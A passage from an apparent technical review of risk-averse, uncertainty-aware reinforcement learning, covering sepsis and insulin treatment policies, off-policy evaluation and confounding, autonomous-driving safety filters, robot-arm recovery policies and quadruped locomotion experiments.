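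Two other studies found that disagreement can shrink for reasons other than more data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that uncertainty estimates from leading methods did not fall steadily as the training data grew, and that they collapsed as the networks became more complex. The study used small networks for classification, so the result may not apply to other problems. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each member of an ensemble is itself an average of many models, the members become more alike as more models are averaged. Averaging 100 independent models cuts the standard deviation to a tenth of a single model's without any new data. Large networks may behave like such averages internally.

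Evidential methods train one network, instead of an ensemble, to predict a distribution over the outcome probabilities, much like a Dirichlet posterior computed from counts. The width of this distribution is supposed to reflect lack of knowledge, but *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found that it stayed almost constant as the training data grew, even while accuracy improved. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) describes the opposite fault, where the best solution puts all the probability on a single point unless the objective includes a term that rewards spread. In both cases the training objective, rather than the amount of data, determines the width. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds that these networks learn nothing from examples for which they predict no evidence, which are the ones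 they most need to learn from.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these methods measure epistemic uncertainty in relative rather than absolute terms. A relative measure can still identify the least familiar states, which may be enough to decide where to collect data. A separate penalty for lack of knowledge also requires the size of the estimate to be accurate, because the designer multiplies it by a weight and compares the result with rewards. Combining the penalties does not solve this problem, since underestimating epistemic uncertainty also makes the total too low.

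A planner can count its records and consider every failure probability that fits them reasonably well, instead of relying on disagreement. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting set of distributions a credal set. After $k$ observations of a hazard without a crash, the paper's set contains every crash probability up to $1 - 0.15^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

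The test used a grid where a car can take a short road across three hazardous cells or a long detour. Each hazardous cell causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the short road ends in a crash on 27 per cent of drives. It still has the higher expected return, 20.4 compared with 14, because the penalty for a crash is only 8. The planners had 1,000 records of every ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazardous one.

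An agent that maximised CVaR using the observed crash frequencies was unsafe while it had too few observations of the hazards. A cell with a crash probability of 0.1 has a 43 per cent chance of showing no crash in eight observations, in which case the agent estimated its crash probability as zero. The agent that maximised CVaR under the worst distribution in the credal set never crashed, however few records it had. The designer sets the size of the credal set and the CVaR level separately, so caution about one kind of uncertainty does not reduce the caution available for the other, as it does under the single budget of the Bayes-adaptive method.

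The result depends on having plenty of data about the detour. With 1,000 safe records for each cell of the detour, the worst-case chance of a crash somewhere along it is 0.046, but with 100 per cell it would be about 0.38. On either road, the worst tenth of drives would then all be crashes, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the detour.

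## Treatment decisions in medicine

Intensive care has become the main medical test case for cautious reinforcement learning. Death is an explicit failure state, doctors cannot try out treatments on critically ill patients to see what happens, and hospitals record vital signs, laboratory results and doses throughout a stay. Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 that is available to credentialed researchers.

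Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes it as the main cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both can do harm, and Fatemi and colleagues note that the treatment itself may contribute to a patient's decline.

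### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018, and most later studies of sepsis have followed its design. It divides each stay into four-hour steps and groups patients' recorded conditions into clusters, which serve as states. Valdettaro and Faisal use the same set-up, with 752 states and recovery and death as terminal states. Each action combines one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors, which makes 25 actions. Survival earns 1 and death 0, and $\gamma = 0.999$, so the value of a state is close to the patient's probability of survival. The agent can choose only actions with at least five records in the current state.

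The original version treated the recorded frequencies as the true transition probabilities and computed the best policy for that model. Such a planner favours actions with lucky records, as it did with the ten routes that had 20 recorded runs each, and chance has a larger effect when there are only five records. If a treatment causes a serious deterioration in 20 per cent of patients, five records will show none with probability 0.33. The rule about rare actions stops the agent from choosing treatments with hardly any data, but it does not correct for luck in the records of the other treatments.

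Even a large database contains few examples of each pair of state and treatment at this level of detail. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) assembled 18,377 stays averaging about 47 hours, or roughly 214,000 four-hour steps. Each pair would have about 11 steps if doctors spread their choices evenly, but their choices are uneven, so many pairs must have far fewer.

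In treatment decisions, a penalty on the return variance would add little information, because the return is close to either 1 or 0 and its mean therefore nearly determines its variance. Valdettaro and Faisal found that aleatoric uncertainty closely tracks estimated survival in the clinical data. It is more useful to guard against errors in the model and to respond to early signs of danger.

### How much depends on the prior

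Valdettaro and Faisal replaced the point estimates with a Dirichlet posterior and optimised average survival over it. Their first prior allowed any state to follow any treatment, with the same small starting count for each. They set this count to 0.072, the value that made the recorded data most probable.

Over 752 states, these counts add up to 54. For a treatment with only five records, the prior therefore supplies 92 per cent of the posterior mean. Even if all five patients had died at once, the estimated chance of immediate death would be only 9 per cent, and most of the remaining probability would be spread evenly over the other states, many of them much better than the patient's current one. Valdettaro and Faisal describe how, as a result, the agent treating a very sick patient prefers a treatment that was tried a few times and always failed to one with many records and occasional success.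 In one state, this raised the estimated survival from about 0.6 to about 0.8, which they consider unreasonable.

Their second prior allows only death and the next states already on record, each with a starting count of 1. If five patients received a treatment and all moved to the same living state, the model gives the next patient a one-in-seven chance of immediate death. With 100 records spread over 20 living states, the chance is one in 121. The prior therefore makes rarely used treatments look riskier, an effect that shrinks as records accumulate.

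This is a strong assumption. Three days of treatment contain 18 steps, so a plan made up entirely of treatments with a one-in-seven risk of death at each step would appear to kill 94 per cent of patients. The prior makes sense if doctors avoid a treatment because they know it is dangerous, but if they avoid it out of habit, the prior keeps the agent from finding an improvement.

With the second prior, the new policy raised estimated survival by about 2.1 per cent on average across the states, compared with the policy based on frequencies, and by 17.8 per cent in the state with the largest gain. Both policies were scored in the conservative model for which only the new one had been optimised, so the gain is weak evidence of a benefit to real patients. Two defensible priors gave different policies and different survival estimates from the same records. Valdettaro and Faisal name this sensitivity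 to the prior as a key limitation, and it looks like a more important finding than the survival gain.

### Warning signs before death

Fatemi and colleagues looked for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Their cohort had 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. One neural network summarised each patient's history. A second estimated $Q_D$, the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment, and a third estimated $Q_R$, the highest achievable probability of recovery after it. They tested the networks on held-out records from 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors.

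Fatemi and colleagues gave a patient's state a red flag if the median of $Q_D$ over the 25 treatments was below $-0.25$ and the median of $Q_R$ was below 0.75. Under the median treatment, such a patient's estimated chance of death is more than a quarter, which is serious but far from the certain death of a true dead end. They warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

| Warning | Non-survivors | Survivors |
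|---|---|---|
| In an apparent dead end up to 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Treatment flagged as harmful 24 hours before the end | over 12% | 0.6% |
| Red flag lasting more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Survivors outnumber non-survivors by more than nine to one, so even small error rates matter. If every test patient had a record 48 hours before the end, the first row would mean about eight correct warnings and five false ones. The last row corresponds to about 92 non-survivors and 13 survivors. A lasting red flag is therefore a fairly reliable sign of danger, but two-thirds of the patients who died never had one.

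To save patients, the method also has to identify the treatments that lead to dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues examined 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors with enough data before and after their first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and organ failure scores. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, around when doctors sharply increased the doses of fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given also had lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 available. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some patients reaching a dead end.

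Other explanations also fit the records. Doctors raise doses because a patient is getting worse, perhaps in ways that the database misses. Even if all 25 treatments were equally good, noise in the estimates would put the fifth-highest above the average by about 0.9 times the noise's standard deviation. Some deaths also follow a decision to stop treatment. The end point includes patients whom staff disconnected from support devices and patients who asked for treatment to end, and clinical notes from the test cases mention a move to comfort care. A low estimate may therefore partly predict what the doctors and the family will decide.

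Killian and colleagues tested their distributional version on a newer database, MIMIC-IV, with 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. They used hourly steps and held out 1,070 survivors and 167 non-survivors. They compared methods across all thresholds using the area under the curve that plots correct warnings against false ones, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| | Mean return only | Whole distribution, judged by CVaR |
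|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty for treatments missing from the data | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone produced more than 80 per cent of the total gain. The gain could not have come from moving a threshold, since the area already covers all thresholds. However, the results do not show whether the attention to bad outcomes matters, or whether both changes mainly stop the networks from overestimating the value of treatments with few records.

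Killian and colleagues also report that their method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. It first flagged survivors and non-survivors earlier by a similar margin, so part of the extra time probably comes from a more sensitive alarm. A ward would have to weigh the earlier warnings against the time staff spend on patients who were going to recover.

### Handing the decision to a clinician

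A program can pass a decision to a doctor when its own estimate is doubtful. According to Valdettaro and Faisal, the method by Joshi and colleagues draws models from a Bayesian posterior and simulates courses of treatment in each. Killian and colleagues write that the method allows the dynamics to change over time and defers based on how likely deferring is to improve the expected return. They also describe a 2020 method by Sonabend and colleagues, which uses a statistical test in each state to decide whether following a human expert would improve on the policy being trained.

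Uncertainty about a treatment's benefit can matter more than the size of the expected benefit. Suppose a program estimates that its treatment would raise survival by 2 percentage points over the doctor's usual choice. If the estimate is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability that the treatment is better is 66 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 98 per cent. A program that recommends a treatment only when this probability is at least 95 per cent would leave the decision to the doctor in the first case and recommend its treatment in the second.

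Deferring to a doctor helps mainly with epistemic uncertainty, since a doctor at the bedside may know something that the records lack. Deferral also takes time, so a program that defers only once its uncertainty is very high may hand over a patient who can no longer be helped. A program with high confidence in a wrong recommendation is the harder problem, since it will not defer at all.

### Insulin for simulated patients

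Glucose control gives faster feedback than sepsis treatment, and researchers have a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. A controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses insulin doses without knowing when the patient will eat or how quickly earlier insulin will act. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much can push glucose low enough to cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

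Liu and colleagues tested their risk gate, which rejects doses with a high predicted risk, on 10 virtual patients. The controller chose a dose every three minutes. It trained on a simulated month for each patient, and the evaluation covered the next 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time glucose spent in range (70 to 180 mg/dL), below it and above it. PID is a conventional feedback controller, Safe-PPO is a more cautious version of PPO, and the belief planner tracks probabilities over the patient's hidden state.

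| Method | Adults: in range | Low | High | Adolescents: in range | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| Risk gate | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

The risk gate kept glucose in range for longest in both groups and ran about nine times as fast as the belief planner. In adults, however, it left glucose low for about an hour a day, compared with about half an hour under PPO, which has no safety mechanism. The risk gate ranked best overall because Liu and colleagues averaged its ranks on the three measures, which treats an hour of low glucose the same as an hour of high glucose. A designer worried about sudden death would weight them differently and might choose Safe-PPO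 for adults. Results also varied widely between patients, and the standard deviation of time in range in adults was 12 points for the risk gate and 17 points for PPO.

The gate's threshold was a predicted risk of 0.25, and the predicted risk was above it in 48 per cent of steps. If that figure refers to the doses the controller actually gave, no dose met the threshold about half the time, and the controller gave the least risky one. The predictions agreed with a later calculation from the patient's simulated response in 98 per cent of steps, but that calculation used the controller's own formula for risk. The agreement therefore shows that the controller predicts its own measure of risk well, but not whether it predicts clinical harm. The threshold does affect safety, because raising it could greatly increase the time spent at low glucose.

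### Estimating survival from other doctors' patients

Researchers who cannot try a policy on patients estimate its results from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, as do Sun and Tang. It gives patient $i$, with return $G_i$, the weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

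where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ gives the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices count for more. Researchers have to estimate $\pi_b$, because the records contain only the treatment that each patient received.

Sun and Tang let the new policy follow its preferred treatment 90 per cent of the time and imitate the clinicians otherwise. Suppose the clinicians choose that treatment half the time. Each agreement then multiplies a patient's weight by 1.9, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.1. After only two disagreements, a patient counts for 1/361 as much as one whose treatment always matched, unless the researchers cap the largest weights, as Sun and Tang do. The effective sample size measures what is left:

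$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

It equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single patient comes to dominate.

The test set contained about 2,750 stays. One policy with hourly steps had an estimated survival rate of 95.8 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for the clinicians, but its effective sample size was only 48. At that survival rate, about two of 48 patients would die. Another policy had an estimated survival rate of 96.9 per cent, with an effective sample size of 2.2. Of the 32 policies that Sun and Tang selected, only three had a 95 per cent interval entirely above the clinicians' survival rate.

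Survival estimates close to 100 per cent tended to come from the smallest effective samples. Picking the policy with the highest estimate is therefore likely to mean picking one with very little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size for this reason, though they chose the cut-offs by hand. They also used a second technique, fitted-Q evaluation, which learns the new policy's value function from the recorded transitions. For one policy, the first technique estimated survival at 90.6 per cent, below the clinicians' rate, while fitted-Q evaluation estimated it at 96.4 per cent, above their rate.

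### When the records omit the reason for a treatment

Both techniques assume that the recorded state includes every factor that influenced the doctor's choice and also affects the outcome. Killian and colleagues mention lifestyle and insurance status as factors that may influence treatment without appearing in the data, and a doctor's impression at the bedside is another.

Suppose half the patients in some recorded state are severely ill and half mildly ill, and only the doctor can tell them apart. A drug lowers mortality from 40 to 30 per cent in the severe cases and from 5 to 4 per cent in the mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. In the records, 27.4 per cent of the patients who received the drug die, compared with 8.5 per cent of the others, so the drug appears to roughly triple mortality even though it lowers mortality in both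 groups.

An agent trained on these records would learn to withhold the drug. Off-policy evaluation would predict 8.5 per cent mortality under that policy, but the true figure would be 22.5 per cent. Giving everyone the drug would lower mortality to 17 per cent.

Cautious methods do not protect against this error. More records of the same kind narrow the posterior around the wrong answer, so a percentile over models, an ensemble and a deferral rule would all treat the error as established fact. Dead-end discovery would flag the drug as dangerous. Killian and colleagues therefore make no causal claims about individual treatments. Their risk estimates can still be useful for predicting outcomes under ordinary care, because predicting death does not require knowing its cause. But the records may not support the step from "patients like this often die" to "avoid this drug."

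### Time between decisions

Nearly all the sepsis studies adopted the AI Clinician's four-hour time steps. In four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. A single averaged reading does not show this sequence. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. They also translated actions between step lengths so they could evaluate each policy on data prepared with any of the four.

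Policies trained with steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, provided that training used the same fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour as the evaluation. The differences were small, though. On four-hour data, estimated survival under policies trained with this fixed estimate was between 94.4 and 94.9 per cent for all four step lengths used in training, with intervals about 4 points wide. Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate, because they give it more chances to disagree with the doctors. On the validation data, the effective sample size went above 350 with eight-hour steps but reached only about 80 with hourly ones.

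A program that checks safety only when it makes a decision can also miss harm in between. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require the patient's state $x_t$ to stay safe throughout the treatment period with high probability:

$$P\big(x_t \text{ is safe for all } t \in [0,T]\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The agent chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check, with a limit on the number of checks. The paper proves that a strict enough test at each check keeps the patient safe until the next one with high probability. Suppose, for example, that blood pressure must not fall below 65 and can drop by at most 10 an hour. The agent can wait two hours before the next check only if the pressure is now at least 85. Otherwise, it must check sooner.

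In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulators from individual patients' records to study treatment choices. On 70 simulated sepsis patients, they compared policies trained on the whole population, on clusters of similar patients and on the single patient. With checks at fixed times, the average organ-failure score (lower is better) after 96 hours was 7.3 for the population policy, 6.6 for the cluster policies and 5.6 for the individual policies. The individual policies are an ideal that no doctor could reach with a new patient, because each was trained in a simulator fitted to that patient's own record.

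Letting the cluster policies choose when to check slightly improved the average organ-failure score, from 7.23 to 7.16, but lowered the share of time with safe lactate levels from 91 to 88 per cent. High lactate is a sign that tissues lack oxygen. In a second test, on patients with dangerously low blood pressure, flexible timing raised the share of safe time from 78 to 96 per cent for the individual policies but lowered it from 77 to 62 per cent for the cluster policies. Wang and colleagues trained each sepsis policy only once and results varied greatly between patients, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a better average condition did not reliably bring more safe time, and a study that reports only average condition could miss this.

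### Checking a policy exactly

A program called a model checker can compute the exact probability of an event in a model with a few hundred states, without simulating patients. Gross applied one to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark with 717 states that Choudhary and colleagues built from about 17,000 patient records. In this model, every policy gives a survival rate between 63.3 and 87.5 per cent, and at least 44 per cent of patients pass through a state of severe organ failure whatever the treatment.

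Gross then trained a neural network to copy the optimal policy and had it practise with a filter that replaced every suboptimal choice. The network reached the maximum survival. But when Gross scrambled its inputs one at a time, the previous four-hour dose of fluids was the most influential input in 93.4 per cent of states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. An ordinary evaluation would have missed this, because survival was already at the maximum. The benchmark may encourage such shortcuts, since the network receives only 716 distinct patient descriptions and can use any input that helps to tell them apart.

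The computed probabilities are exact only for the model, and are affected by errors in its transition probabilities and by any hidden confounding. The 87.5 per cent also comes from searching for the policy that looks best, which is what made the AI Clinician's estimates doubtful. Checking against a set of plausible models would be more informative about safety. Choudhary and colleagues intended the benchmark for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

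Survival figures from different studies are not comparable either. Mortality under even the best policy in the benchmark is 12.5 per cent, more than twice the 5.9 per cent recorded in Sun and Tang's cohort. The benchmark counts deaths within 90 days, while Sun and Tang count patients as survivors if they are alive at discharge or at the end of the record. Mortality was 9.6 per cent in Fatemi and colleagues' cohort and 13.5 per cent in Killian and colleagues'.

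### What a trial would have to compare

The sepsis results come from past records and models fitted to them, and the glucose results come from a simulator, so none of them is evidence from a clinical trial. Fatemi and colleagues had not yet tested their flags on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments. Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had begun to apply their method with clinicians.

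A hospital could first record such a system's warnings without showing them to anyone. This would measure false alarms on current patients at no risk to them, but would not show whether doctors act on the warnings or whether acting on them helps. To learn that, researchers would have to assign patients or wards at random. A trial against usual care would test the whole system, including how doctors respond to it. To test whether the caution itself helps, researchers would also need a group whose doctors use a risk-neutral version.

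If mortality is 9.6 per cent under usual care and 7.6 per cent with the system, such a trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the risk-neutral version achieved half of that reduction, showing that the cautious version is better would take about 11,700 patients in each group.

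## Driving, robots and transport

In driving, robotics and public transport, failure means a collision, a fall or a service breakdown. The risk measures are the same as in medicine. For example, *SEVI* estimates a robot's probability of failure. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mean-variance criterion to plan spacecraft inspections, because the loss from one failed operation can exceed the gains from many routine ones.

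Here, though, engineers can let a policy crash thousands of times in a simulator before it controls a real machine. The driving and robot controllers described below also act much faster, typically 10 to 50 times a second, which leaves no time to ask an expert about a doubtful case. An automatic fallback can take over instead, for instance by braking or backing away.

Even unlimited simulated trips do not remove an agent's epistemic uncertainty about the real world, because they teach it how the simulator behaves but not how the simulator differs from the road. None of the studies below documents a deployed system. The controllers for full-size cars and buses ran only in simulation, and the robots and a small model car ran only in researchers' own trials.

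### Crossing an intersection

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train a simulated car to cross a four-lane intersection without traffic lights. The reward includes 50 for arriving and −50 for a collision. Five networks each predict 32 quantiles of the return, as in distributional reinforcement learning, and the policy maximises the average of the five networks' CVaRs at the 25 per cent level.

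This average ignores disagreement between the networks. If one network predicts a return of 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty, their average CVaR is 5. If the agent pooled the two predictions, returns of 10 and 0 would be equally likely and the CVaR would be 0. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove in *RACER* that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never above the average of the separate CVaRs.

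In Li and colleagues' framework, disagreement affects the car through a safety filter instead. Let $h$ be the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the required distance, so that $h$ is negative when the car is too close. The filter takes the action nearest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$h_{\text{next}} - h + \hat w + \delta(\sigma) + \kappa h \ge 0 ,$$

where $h_{\text{next}}$ is the predicted value one step later and $\hat w$ is a learned correction for errors in that prediction. In one version of the filter $\kappa = 0.1$. Without the terms $\hat w$ and $\delta$, $h$ could then shrink by at most a tenth in each step and would never fall below zero.

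The term $\delta(\sigma)$ is positive when the estimated uncertainty $\sigma$ is below its 95th percentile and negative above it, and it falls twice as fast beyond the 97.5th. This makes the filter looser than usual in most situations and stricter in the most uncertain ones. At $h = 0$, the standard rule forbids any further decrease in $h$, but a positive $\delta$ can allow it, so the standard proof of safety no longer applies. Because the required distance includes a buffer, a slightly negative $h$ does not yet mean a collision.

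The uncertainty $\sigma$ combines disagreement between the networks with the spread each network predicts among bad outcomes. The filter therefore reacts the same way to a familiar but erratic situation as to a largely unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues tested the car on trips to random destinations in ordinary traffic and on left turns through denser traffic. A violation is a collision or a traffic offence that ends the episode, and a car is stuck if it runs out of time. SAC is a standard algorithm without safety constraints. Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when predicted risk passes a threshold, and USL repeatedly adjusts an action to reduce its predicted cost. All figures except speed are percentages of episodes.

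| Method | Ordinary: success | Violation | Stuck | Speed (m/s) | Dense: success | Violation | Stuck | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4 | 21.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 61.3 | 35.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Recovery RL | 43.0 | 15.0 | 42.0 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 15.8 | 47.3 | 5.4 |
| USL | 88.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 81.6 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Full framework | 92.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 86.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
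| Without the filter | 89.4 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 83.3 | 15.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 9.2 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 88.1 | 3.2 |

The full framework had far fewer violations than SAC, but its car drove 14 per cent more slowly in ordinary traffic and 23 per cent more slowly in dense traffic. Most of the reduction in violations came from the learned policy, since the version without a filter cut violations in dense traffic from 35.3 to 15.5 per cent. With the CVaR level set to 10 per cent, the car tended to freeze because it treated normal traffic as dangerous, while a risk-neutral policy had more violations.

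In dense traffic, the filter that ignores uncertainty had the lowest overall violation rate because the car hardly moved. But among episodes that ended in either a success or a violation, its violation rate was 29 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the full framework. Li and colleagues explain that the filter was so strict that it also kept the car from gathering the experience it needed to learn.

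This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of adapting to uncertainty. Li and colleagues tuned one version of the filter for the lowest violation rate, and a nearly stationary car does well on that measure. A looser fixed filter might have removed much of the freezing and would be the natural simple baseline. The competing methods were all learned policies, so the results also don't show how an ordinary rule-based driver would have done.

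Even in ordinary traffic, the full framework had violations in 4.5 per cent of crossings, or about one in 22. Human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that, so these tests provide little evidence about fatal crashes. The surrounding cars also followed a programmed driving model in both training and testing. Computing a decision took 22 milliseconds on average and always less than 60, within the 100 available.

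Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, use explicit warning signs instead of a return distribution. Their controller monitors the mismatch between the planned and actual path, the time to collision, and unusual readings from the laser scanner. It gives each sign a danger level $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and combines them as

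$$1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i r_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

When the score passes a threshold, the controller blends the policy's action with a safer one, and a person can override both. The weights $w_i$ matter a great deal. With equal weights, one sign at its maximum gives a score of 0.33, while three signs at half strength give 0.42, so an imminent collision could score lower than three moderate warnings. In one simulator, the car completed 85 per cent of its test drives. This fell to 68 per cent when an attacker interfered with the steering and acceleration commands, and to 80 per cent when false laser readings showed a nonexistent obstacle.

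### Learning on real machines

Stachowicz and Levine trained a tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road on real terrain, where a rollover could damage the car and meant a person had to set it upright. The agent maximises CVaR, using an ensemble to represent both randomness in outcomes and its own lack of knowledge. It also starts with narrow limits on its actions, such as a low top speed, and widens them only when the estimated CVaR of actions near the limit is high enough.

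The car reached speeds more than 10 per cent higher than with the comparison methods. It had fewer than half as many failures during training, and almost none at high speed. Caution did not reduce performance here, probably because each crash interrupts learning. However, this car carried no passengers, so crashes were more acceptable than they would be in a vehicle that did.

A robot arm can often back away from danger, and *SEVI* uses this for its fallback. A network called the safety critic examines each action that the task policy proposes. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, $\hat\rho$, and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate, $u$. The robot then takes the action

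$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat\rho < \tau_{\text{risk}} \text{ and } u < \tau_{\text{epi}},\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The recovery policy learns beforehand from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot away from near-failures. It keeps control until the task policy proposes an action that passes both tests. The safety layer changes only the robot's actions, not the task policy's objective.

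In the hardware test, a robot arm learned to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. The recovery policy had 200 demonstrations. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions, and the researchers then tested each final policy 50 times. The table gives averages across sessions, with unsafe events counted during training.

| Method | Final success | Unsafe events per session |
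|---|---|---|
| No safety layer (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Constrained learning without recovery | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery based on risk, standard critic | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery based on risk, SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery based on risk or uncertainty (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

Adding the uncertainty threshold halved the number of unsafe events and raised final success by 17 percentage points (last two rows). This is some of the best hardware evidence for treating predicted risk and lack of knowledge separately, though it comes from three sessions on one task. Unsafe events still happened about every 12 minutes on average. The comparison did not include a simple rule that stops the arm when the measured force gets too high.

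SEVI's critic is an evidential network, and the uncertainty estimates of such networks may not shrink as data accumulate. The researchers checked for this by training the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recordings from one region where failures occur. The estimated uncertainty fell with each increase in data. The critic needed about 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble, but the arm acted only every 100 milliseconds, so an ensemble would also have been fast enough.

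The fallback helps only if the critic detects the danger. On the USB task, the critic detected 82 per cent of unsafe trajectories in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) builds caution into the learning rule. Before each update, the algorithm finds a policy close to the current one that it estimates to be worse, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the current policy. In a simplified setting, this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to rare safe ones. Mani and colleagues report fewer failures during training and better trade-offs between safety and reward, but only on simulated tasks.

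### Walking robots

A walking robot can usually get up after a fall or be lifted, so researchers can count falls on real machines. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) trains a four-legged robot to maximise CVaR, varying the simulator's physics so that the policy also works on hardware. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the operator adjust how much risk the robot takes. On an obstacle course, a cautious setting suited the stairs, but the robot climbed a high obstacle only with a risk-seeking one.

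*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) provides more detailed hardware results. The method maximises expected return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a threshold, which follows a moving average of the policy's value at risk during training. Since CVaR is never above value at risk at the same level, the policy usually falls short of the threshold, so the constraint continually pushes it to improve its worst episodes rather than setting a fixed limit on falls.

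The policies were trained on flat simulated ground and tested on a Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground, on a ramp, and on artificial grass that hid soft cones 11 centimetres high. PPO has no CVaR constraint.

| Policy | Flat: time | Ramp: success | Ramp: time | Grass: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 18.0 s | 55% | 19.0 s | 85% |
| CVaR at 25% | 15.0 s | 70% | 12.5 s | 60% |
| PPO | 12.0 s | 30% | 7.4 s | 55% |

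All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground, but the most cautious one took 50 per cent longer than PPO. On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb in 30 per cent of trials, which made up about two-thirds of its failures there. PPO failed mainly by losing balance, so the success rates alone understate how much more stable the most cautious policy was.

Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials of each policy in each setting, but success rates such as 55 and 85 per cent are possible with 20 trials and not with 15. If they ran 20, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent on the ramp is unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.03$, Fisher's exact test). The difference between 85 and 55 per cent on grass is less certain ($p \approx 0.08$).

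The best level of caution also varied in simulation. The policy trained at the 5 per cent level did best under four of the eight kinds of disturbance. With delayed commands or drifting sensor errors, its average and worst-case returns were nearly twice PPO's. The policy trained at the 25 per cent level did best under two others, and PPO did best under the remaining two, which were closest to the training conditions.

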